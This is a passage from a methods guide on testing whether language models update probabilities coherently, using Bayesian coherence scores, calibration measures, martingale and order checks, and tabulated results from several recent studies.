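|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (percentage points) | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

The errors are averages over coins that landed heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. A model that ignored every flip and always answered 50% would have an average error of about 18 points. Qwen 2.5 3B did clearly worse than that when it received one flip at a time and only slightly better with ten per message. Since a per-step test normally gives evidence one piece at a time, a small model's low score may be partly due to the format.

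### Working out a user's type

A second BayesBench task with an exact Bayesian answer is closer to the opponent example. The model sees 50 film ratings from one user, one at a time, and must work out which of four types the user belongs to. It also predicts how the user would rate one more film. Samanta and colleagues derived the types from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and replaced titles and genres with neutral labels so that knowledge of films would not help. The prompt gives each type's share of all users (12% to 42%) and its average rating for every film in the sequence.

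Samanta and colleagues scored both answers by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answer to match the Bayesian one. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the worst possible.

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
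| Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user's type but worse at giving probabilities for the next rating. They may have put too much probability on a single rating. If the Bayesian answer gives four stars a 35% probability and divides the rest among the other ratings, a model that is certain of four stars has a distance of 65, even though four stars may be the best guess.

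The distances for user type are large, but they may not be due entirely to updating errors. The Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of each type's ratings, while the prompt gave the models only averages. Each model's latest guess about the type also stayed in the conversation as its reply, so an early mistake could have influenced later answers. Even so, the small models did poorly. For comparison, if the Bayesian answer were 82% for one type and 6% for each of the others, a model that answered 25% for every type would have a distance of 57.

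Samanta and colleagues found related problems in a medical task that has no exact Bayesian answer. When patients described their symptoms accurately, the models often classified urgent cases as emergencies, with error rates of 54% to 95%. In five of the seven models, the probability of the correct urgency level was 5 to 17 percentage points lower when the model talked with a simulated patient than when it just received the same facts. Scores from live conversations are therefore not directly comparable with scores from fixed prompts.

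### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost every choice that a tester has to make:

| Study | Source of the likelihoods | How the belief was read | Models | Evidence | Size of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | The tested model's text probabilities | Probabilities of names | Pre-trained | One remark | Too small |
| Gupta and colleagues | A coin | Probabilities of "heads" and "tails" | Pre-trained and instruction-tuned | Up to 100 flips | Too much weight on recent flips |
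| Samanta and colleagues, coin task | A coin | Probabilities of multiple-choice answers | Instruction-tuned | 100 flips | Often too small in small models and too large in large ones |

Imran and colleagues took their likelihoods from text probabilities, and noise in those probabilities lowers the slope, which can explain part of the under-updating they found. The likelihoods for a coin don't contain this noise.

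But noisy likelihoods are unlikely to be the only reason. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes an earlier test, EvolveCast, in which models stated a probability before and after reading a news item, for 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The EvolveCast researchers also reported that updates tended to be too small, even though they used changes in a community forecast as their reference and needed no text likelihoods. This is only modest support, because their main text does not directly compare the size of the models' updates with the size of the human updates.

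The over-updating in BayesBench may come partly from how the question is asked. The coin prompt asks the model to predict the next flip and answer only A or B. If a coin lands heads 25% of the time, the best prediction is always tails. A model trained to give the best answer could estimate the 25% correctly and still give tails a probability near 100%. Rotating the options removes a preference for a letter but not this effect. A tester who asked the same models to state the probability of heads might find much less over-updating.

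Post-training may add to the effect. Samanta and colleagues link the extreme answers to post-training and cite OpenAI's finding that it made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate. The coin-flip results of Gupta and colleagues fit this only partly, because instruction tuning made Llama and Gemma react more strongly to recent flips but made Mistral react less strongly. Post-training also can't be the whole explanation in BayesBench, where the small models had been instruction-tuned too and often updated too little.

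The disagreement about model size is easiest to study in Pythia, because both Imran and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues tested pre-trained Pythia models using token probabilities. The BCC rose from 0.505 to 0.681 with size, but performance on coin flips did not improve. Since the training and the way beliefs were read were similar, they are unlikely to explain the contrast. The kind of evidence is a more likely explanation, because connecting "social observers" with Jane Austen requires knowledge of books and language, which larger models have more of, while interpreting a coin flip requires almost none. Part of the rise in the BCC may therefore come from better understanding of the evidence rather than better updating.

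This comparison is imperfect because the two studies also used different scores. The distance from the correct coin prediction includes errors in the model's starting belief, which the BCC leaves out. A tester could settle the question by calculating the BCC of the Pythia models on a task with stated likelihoods, such as the opponent example.

### Models without a published score

A search of preprints posted from August 2025 to October 2026 found only one later study that reports BCCs, by Sobotka and colleagues, who measured them in games. It found no BCCs on Imran and colleagues' data for instruction-tuned models, reasoning models or pre-trained models with more than 15 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run Imran and colleagues' test on most closed models, because it requires the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies.

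The search found a BCC for only three closed models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6), all for verbal beliefs in the same kind of game. It found none for any model released after March 2026.

Older models' scores are a poor guide to what these newer ones would achieve. The reasoning models that calculated exact posteriors for Filbry and colleagues worked with invented protein classes, so they could not rely on remembered facts. With tools for running code, they also came close to the correct answers in a harder version of the task, where the likelihoods have no simple formula and have to be approximated. These results are not BCCs, but they suggest that current reasoning models would score far above 0.74 when the prompt states the likelihoods. They are less informative about everyday text, where the model has to estimate how probable a remark is.

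For a new open-weight model, the tester can use the data and code that Imran and colleagues published. It is best to run them first on Llama 3.1 8B, which should give a BCC of 0.739 and a slope of 0.457, and then on the new model. If the new model returns only text, no published table is comparable, so the tester should score an older model with exactly the same prompts as a reference.

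## What a score can and cannot show, and which checks to add

A BCC near 1 shows that a model's updates rise and fall with the likelihood ratios the tester supplied, but not that the model's beliefs are true or that it acts on them. A low BCC doesn't always mean that a model is incoherent. The checks below fill these gaps, and several reuse readings the tester already has.

### Coherent beliefs can be false

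Suppose a model mixes up the two types in the opponent example. It believes that type 1 plays A with probability 0.63 and type 2 with probability 0.28, so each A raises its log-odds for type 1 by 0.81 instead of lowering them. If the tester takes the likelihoods from the model, every observed update equals the expected one, and the BCC and the update slope are both 1. But if the opponent is type 1, the model's log-odds for type 1 fall by about 0.25 per round on average. After ten rounds, the model typically assigns type 1 a probability of about 7%.

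If the tester calculated the BCC with the likelihoods from the prompt, the same answers would score −1, so the problem disappears when the tester knows the true likelihoods. Nobody knows them for evidence such as news reports or laboratory results, so there the tester needs to compare the model's beliefs with outcomes.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if false. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its real belief. Calibration is a narrower requirement that, for example, about 70% of the claims a model rates 70% likely are true.

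In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to biology. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The hypothesis comes from a real experiment whose result is withheld from the model. The model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some not, and outputs the probability that the hypothesis is true. A second set of hypotheses concerns genes that cancer cells need to survive, and a third concerns genetic variants that affect human traits. Each set has 2,000 test cases, half of them true.

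The researchers tested an open model, Qwen3-30B, with and without written reasoning, and two leading closed models. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, on similar hypotheses with known answers, using proper scores as the training target. The ranking score below is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking score |
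|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, immediate answer | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| 50% every time | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

The four models without the extra training ranked hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were mostly too low, and so far off that answering 50% every time would have scored better.

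Igoe and colleagues read each model's belief after every result on a smaller set of 256 cases per domain. By the sixteenth result, Qwen3 with immediate answers had moved furthest towards the truth, even though it was the worst forecaster of all. It had moved 4.37 decibans on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, compared with 3.65 for the Ibis0 classifier and only 1.39 for Claude Opus 5.

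To test whether updates were the right size, Igoe and colleagues compared them with outcomes. They grouped updates by size, compared only those that began from similar beliefs, and measured how much more often the hypothesis was true after large upward updates than after updates near zero. The outcome slope is 1 if the actual odds increase tenfold when the model multiplies its odds by ten. A value below 1 means that the model over-reacts, which is the opposite of what it means for the update slope.

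Every model had an outcome slope below 1. For Qwen3 with immediate answers the slope was 0.13, so when an update multiplied its odds by ten, the actual odds rose by only about a third. The slope was 0.41 for the classifier and 0.89 for Ibis0 with immediate answers, the only model whose confidence interval included 1. Random variation in a model's answers also pushes this slope towards zero, and most of the models gave only one sampled answer per reading. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so random variation can't explain its 0.41. The 0.89 for Ibis0 excludes the 68% of cases in which it repeated its previous probability exactly.

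The study did not collect likelihoods from the models, so it can't show whether Qwen3 was coherent. Qwen3's large updates may have followed from a mistaken view of how informative the experiments were, or they may not have followed from its other beliefs. To find out which, a tester can also ask for the likelihoods and calculate a BCC.

Measuring only the BCC would have missed much of the models' error. When Igoe and colleagues corrected each model's log-odds with a fitted multiplier and a fitted constant, Qwen3's Brier score fell from 0.334 to 0.232. This correction multiplies every update by the same number, so the BCC, which is a correlation, stays the same.

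A model can be perfectly calibrated and still ignore all evidence. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers 50% does this. Measuring accuracy doesn't replace measuring calibration, either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Two sentences in two orders

A more fundamental objection is that multiplying a language model's token probabilities gives a consistent probability distribution over strings of text, whatever the model has learned. For example, take all the texts that a model would write in the form "My favourite author is … I prefer reading …". Of those that end with "social observers", the share that name Austen is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. No model could fail a test of this, because the test would only check arithmetic.

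Imran and colleagues' test compares two strings, one with the author first and one with the evidence (the reading taste) first. In the earlier example, the odds of Austen against Shakespeare were 3 to 2 when the author came first and 1 to 1 when the evidence came first, which made the observed update too small by ln 1.5 = 0.41. Probability theory does not require these odds to be equal, because the strings are different events.

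Both figures might be correct predictions of what people write. People who have just named Austen may like to explain why, while people who begin with their taste for social observers may go on to name a less obvious author. A model that predicted human text perfectly would reproduce this difference, which would lower its BCC. A perfect predictor's highest possible score is therefore below 1 by some unknown amount, so we don't know how much of the gap between 0.743, the best published score in that study, and 1 is a fault.

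The test treats the model's probabilities as beliefs about a speaker. The speaker's favourite author and taste in reading don't depend on which the prompt mentions first, and "A and B" is the same claim as "B and A". Someone with beliefs about the speaker should therefore give both orders the same odds, unless the order itself is evidence about the speaker. Here it is weak evidence, because the tester chose the order.

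This reply seems right to the extent that people want to use the probabilities as beliefs. But the objection changes what a low score means. The score shows that the model's text predictions do not add up to a single set of beliefs about the speaker, but not whether they predict text well. The objection is weaker for verbal beliefs, because a question such as "How likely is it that this person's favourite author is Austen?" is directly about the claim, and a user will take the answer as a statement about it.

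To measure how much the wording contributes, a tester can begin every prompt with a line such as "Here are two facts about one reader, in random order" and repeat the test with several phrasings. If the difference between the two orders shrinks, habits of conversation were causing part of it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests assigning the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions and testing coherence within that role, because it isn't clear that probabilities stated in different roles should agree.

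### Beliefs and choices

A model may give one set of probabilities when it answers questions and behave as if it had another. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such a split in the coin-flip experiments in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They measured each belief both by the probability of heads when the model continued the sequence and by the model's stated estimate of the number of heads in the next 100 flips.

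Given a record of 64 coin flips, Llama 3.1 8B produced continuations that followed the share of heads with a slope of 0.74, but its stated estimates had a slope of only 0.02. When a source gave the coin's rate of heads instead, the stated estimates responded but the continuations hardly did, with a slope of 0.01. Asking for the probability of the next flip instead of the number of heads in 100 narrowed the difference for small models but did not remove it. A tester could therefore give the same model a good or bad score by choosing how to measure its beliefs.

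One check is whether the model's choices fit its stated probabilities. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* does this for medical diagnosis, and derives conditions under which the reported probabilities cannot be the true beliefs of any rational agent, given what the model chose. For example, suppose a model treats a patient it thinks has a 20% chance of a disease, but doesn't treat a patient it thinks has a 40% chance, when the costs and benefits are the same. No stable set of preferences for treating the sick and leaving the healthy untreated explains both choices, so at least one of the stated probabilities is not the belief behind the decision.

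In the opponent example, the tester can offer the model a choice between two tickets with the same prize. One wins if the opponent is type 1, and the other wins with a known chance, such as 35%. The tester raises or lowers the known chance until the model switches tickets, and the switching point is the probability the model acts on. Because the prizes are equal, the model's attitude to risk doesn't matter. By finding the switching point before and after an A, the tester gets an observed update based only on choices. The tester can score these updates against the usual expected updates and compare the result with the BCC for verbal beliefs.

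The evidence that stated beliefs guide action is mixed. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* compared beliefs inferred from the biochemical experiments that models chose with beliefs estimated from their written reasoning. Across more than 670,000 pairs, the two had a correlation of 0.76, so the models tended to choose the options they called promising. But although the models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, the strength of that stated intention had no correlation with how novel or rare their chosen experiments were.

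A choice check detects a mismatch between a model's stated beliefs and its choices, which no correlation of verbal updates can reveal. It does not detect bad updating if the model acts consistently on the resulting beliefs.

### Equal beliefs, unequal evidence

Suppose two people each watch flips of an unfamiliar coin, and both begin by treating every bias as equally likely. One sees one head in two flips, and the other sees 20 heads in 40. Both should give the next flip a 50% chance of heads, but after one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 51.2%. A belief therefore has a content, the current probability, and a weight, the amount of evidence behind it.

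When the hypotheses are fully specified, the amount of evidence behind a belief does not affect the next update. If the opponent is either type 1 or type 2 with known probabilities, an A is worth −0.81 whether a belief of 50% comes from no moves or from 20 balanced ones. The amount of evidence matters when the unknown is a rate, because earlier evidence then changes the likelihood of the next observation. Measuring only the current belief cannot show how much evidence is behind it.

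Li and colleagues measured weight as follows:

1. Give the model evidence that a coin lands heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, for example as 64 flips written out.
2. Add m new flips, usually 16, of which either 25% or 75% are heads.
3. Read the model's new estimate, and fit a line that predicts it from the old share of heads and the new one. Let a be the slope on the old share and S the slope on the new share.
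4. Calculate the weight, w = m × a/S.

A Bayesian who starts out considering every coin bias equally likely and sees 64 flips and then 16 more has a = 64/82 = 0.78 and S = 16/82 = 0.20, which gives w = 64. A model with a = 0.50 and S = 0.25 has w = 32, so it treats the first 64 flips as if there had been only 32. If a model compresses all its probabilities towards 50%, both slopes shrink by the same factor, so w stays the same.

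Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They presented the evidence either as a record of every flip or as a summary of the counts. For a Bayesian the two are equivalent, and 64 flips are worth 64 in either form. These are the results for five of the larger models when they answered without reasoning first:

| Model | Record, heads in 100 flips | Summary, heads in 100 flips | Record, next flip | Summary, next flip |
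|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weight depended on the form of the evidence and on the question, and it was no closer to 64 in the largest models than in the smallest. In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues picked cases in which a record and a summary had led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 flips to both. The estimate from the summary then moved farther in four of the six models that they ran themselves, and the estimate from the record moved farther in a fifth. In these five models, the larger move was 1.6 to 2.5 times the smaller one.

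When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old and new counts and worked from the total, even where they had miscounted. With reasoning, they gave the 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 flips, whether the flips were presented as a summary or a record. Among closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record. Reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5 cannot be switched off, which may explain its result.

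Li and colleagues also set beliefs by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's hidden states. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, steering produced the same current prediction as a real record. After 16 new flips, at most 12% of the steering effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the steering effect in place, so the new evidence had removed it rather than the added length. In Qwen3.8-27B, the steering effect could last as well as the effect of a real record.

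A BCC measured on evidence written out in full may not apply to a model that works from a summary of an earlier conversation, so the tester should score the two kinds of evidence separately. The weight check reveals differences that an ordinary BCC would hide by averaging, but it needs repeated observations, so it cannot replace the BCC when the evidence is a single remark about novels.

### Predictable updates

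One check, described earlier for long exchanges, is to regress changes in probability on prior probability. It relies on the fact that Bayesians cannot predict the direction of their own next update, a property that makes their sequence of probabilities a martingale. The check requires neither likelihoods nor outcomes.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) named the slope of this regression the Martingale Score. They applied it to models that reasoned about a question without receiving new outside evidence. The questions came from forecasting sites, an internet forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on which research papers a conference should accept. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed.

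With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and task, which covered six models from 2024 and 2025, three kinds of instructions and three tasks. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the forum. At 0.103, beliefs of 80% and 20% move about 6 percentage points further apart with each step. He et al. call this pattern entrenchment. In forecasting, scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores. When two copies of a model debated each other instead, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero.

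He and colleagues did not correct for errors in reading beliefs. Suppose a reading comes out too high by chance. The prior is then too high and the change that follows is too low, so errors of this kind tilt the slope downwards. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* gives the size of the bias for a perfect Bayesian:

Measured slope = −(variance of the reading error) / (variance of the true belief + variance of the reading error)

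With a true variance of 0.04 and an error variance of 0.01, the slope is −0.20, and a perfect reasoner appears to over-react. The correction uses the belief one step earlier, bₜ₋₁, whose error is independent of the other two:

Corrected slope = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

In a simulation of 300 runs with an exact Bayesian and realistic noise, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002, with an interval that included zero. Independent reading errors can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because such errors would have lowered the scores. In the biochemical study, where new data arrived at each step, the slopes stayed negative after correction. These results are compatible because a model may show entrenchment when reasoning alone and still over-react to new data.

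The check also works without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* describes an experiment in which models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers left in the text. Repeating an answer adds no information, but the models' probabilities drifted at first and settled only after many repetitions.

A martingale check can fail even when a model is coherent, because evidence arrives with its true probabilities, which may differ from the model's. Suppose the two types play A with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but a model assigns them 0.1 and 0.9 and otherwise follows Bayes' rule exactly. One A lowers its belief in type 1 from 0.50 to 0.10. A second A, which has a probability of 0.52, would lower it to 0.01, and a B would return it to 0.50, so on average the belief rises to 0.25. If the first move is B instead, the belief rises to 0.90 and then falls to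 0.75 on average. Across these cases, regressing the change in belief on the current belief gives a slope of −0.37, yet the model's BCC would be 1 if calculated with its own likelihoods.

Bad models other than those that ignore all evidence can also pass. The model that mixed up the two types has a slope of zero if both types are equally common, because its belief in type 1 always equals a correct reasoner's belief in type 2. This model scores −1 on the BCC with known likelihoods, which reveals the error.

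### Changing the order

If the order of the evidence carries no information, the final belief should not depend on it. In the opponent example, the log-odds for type 1 should end at −0.15 whether the moves are A then B or B then A. A model with a prior weight of 0.5 and an evidence weight of 1 ends at +0.26 after A then B and at −0.48 after B then A, which correspond to probabilities of 0.56 and 0.38. To check for this, the tester presents the same evidence in several orders, in separate conversations, and compares the final log-odds. The tester should state in the prompt that the order is arbitrary.

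In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The evidence came either with the items most favourable to conviction first or in the reverse order. Without any instruction on how to update, the models' verdicts depended partly on the order. For trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the researchers also compared the models' beliefs with approximate Bayesian ones. The correlations were moderate for large models and weaker for small ones.

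Igoe and colleagues ran a similar check on their biology data. The Ibis0 classifier had the best Brier score of all the models, but among the Ibis0 versions it gave the most extra weight to early evidence (about one deciban) and was the worst at combining evidence. When a supporting result and a matching opposing result are shown together, their combined weight should equal the sum of their separate weights. The two figures differed by 4.16 decibans for the classifier (a factor of 2.6 in the odds), by 7.54 for Qwen3 with immediate answers, and by less than 1 for the other two Ibis0 versions. Some difference may be justified if the two results are not independent given the hypothesis, but a dependence on arbitrary order is never justified.

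Order checks can reveal a fault even when every step gets a perfect BCC score. If a model's likelihoods change with the order of the evidence, each update may match them exactly, yet the final beliefs may still differ depending on the order. But a model that makes only a quarter of every required update passes the order check, because its updates add up to the same total in any order.

### Wider sets of questions

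Because the BCC uses only odds, it cannot show whether a model's probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model, asked in separate conversations, gives type 1 a probability of 0.40 and type 2 a probability of 0.45. If it sold bets at those prices, a bookmaker could buy both for 85 cents and collect a dollar for certain. Bruno de Finetti proved that prices avoid every such sure loss exactly when they obey the laws of probability, a theorem that *Revealed Rationality* uses as its starting point. The size of the worst sure loss measures how incoherent the model is. As *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) recounts, linear programming, a standard method, can calculate this loss.

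To run the check, the tester lists a few mutually exclusive possibilities, forms combinations such as "type 1 or type 2", and asks the model for the probability of each in a separate conversation.

In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou combined several such requirements in a test called CoherenceBench, which checks whether confidence obeys the structure of probability, is faithful, and is useful. Models gave logically easier questions less confidence than harder ones 31% of the time. Common methods that reduced calibration error left the structural violations unchanged, which is strong evidence that a good calibration score can't replace a coherence test. Matta and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty for sure losses. It was more structurally coherent than a model trained on the Brier score, including on data unlike the training data.

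These sets of questions test a model's beliefs at one moment. A model whose beliefs were perfectly consistent but never changed would pass, so the questions supplement the update test but cannot replace it.

### Control runs

In addition to the checks on the model described so far, three controls check the test itself by showing what score it gives when the right answer is known.

The tester should also run the whole test on an untrained model, which is the same network with random parameters. This model has learned nothing, so its BCC should be near zero. A clearly higher score must come from the prompts or the calculations. The BCE doesn't work for this check because it gives a good score to a model whose updates are tiny.

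**Shuffled evidence.** The tester keeps the observed updates and randomly reassigns the expected updates among pieces of evidence in the same category. The expected updates for one piece of evidence should move together, and each should stay matched to the same hypotheses. The tester repeats this a thousand times to find the scores that arise when the content of the evidence cannot matter.

The BCC after shuffling may be well above zero if a model favours Austen over Dickens after any remark about books, as in the earlier example, and its likelihoods also favour Austen. If such general tendencies account for half of the variation in both updates and agree perfectly, while the other half is unrelated, the BCC is 0.50 both before and after shuffling. The tester can remove the tendencies by subtracting each pair's average from both updates and computing the BCC on what remains.

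Shuffling the evidence inside the prompt is a different experiment, and its results are harder to interpret. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* discusses an earlier study in which models performed no worse after the researchers randomly swapped the results of past experiments. This could mean the models ignored the evidence, but the paper suggests another possible explanation. The shuffled prompt still listed the same past experiments, and the models in the biochemical study tended to choose new experiments close to the listed ones. Swapping the results may therefore have changed the models' search very little.

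**A simulated Bayesian.** Reading errors lower the score of even a perfect reasoner, so the tester should find out how high a score is possible:

1. Ask the model for some of its beliefs several times, and calculate the standard deviation of the log-odds across repetitions.
2. Calculate the exact Bayesian beliefs for every case in the test.
3. Add random errors of the measured size to these beliefs, and apply the same clipping and rounding as for the model.
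4. Score the simulated answers exactly as the model's answers, and repeat many times.

In the opponent example, with 50 sampled answers per reading, each update has an error of about 0.42. The expected updates have a standard deviation of 0.74, so a perfect Bayesian would have a BCC of about 0.74/√(0.74² + 0.42²) = 0.87. A model that scores 0.85 is therefore close to the highest score the test allows. If the likelihoods come from the model's text probabilities, the simulation should also add errors to the expected updates.

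### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High BCC but poor Brier score | False likelihoods that the model applies consistently, a poor starting belief, or updates of the wrong size | Measure the outcome slope, and test the model on a task with stated likelihoods |
| Low BCC for token probabilities but high BCC for verbal beliefs | The two orders of the text are not equivalent as writing | Reword both orders and tell the model that the order is arbitrary |
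| High BCC but low update slope | Under-updating, or noisy likelihood ratios | Simulate a Bayesian with the same errors, and measure each likelihood ratio twice |
| Low BCC and erratic answers to repeated questions | Reading errors | Average more answers, and compare the score with that of the simulated Bayesian |
| BCC that falls over a long exchange | Real decay, a low prior weight, weaker evidence or saturated readings | End the same history in two ways |
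| Final belief depends on the order of the evidence | A low prior weight, or extra weight for early evidence | Fit the prior and evidence weights separately for each position |
| Negative Martingale Score | Reading errors, over-reaction, or likelihoods that are too extreme | Apply the correction with the earlier belief, then measure the outcome slope |
| Positive Martingale Score | Entrenchment, or likelihoods that are too weak | Score the updates on evidence with known likelihoods |
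| Good verbal score but choices that do not fit | The stated belief does not guide the model's actions | Find the switching points between tickets and score those updates |
| Same current belief but different responses to new evidence | The weight depends on the form of the evidence | Compare a record with a summary, and have the model write out the counts |
| Shuffled evidence scores nearly as well as the real evidence | General tendencies to favour some hypotheses | Subtract each pair's average, and add evidence that favours other hypotheses |
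| Probabilities that do not add up to one | Separate answers that the model never reconciles | Calculate the worst sure loss over a wider set of questions |
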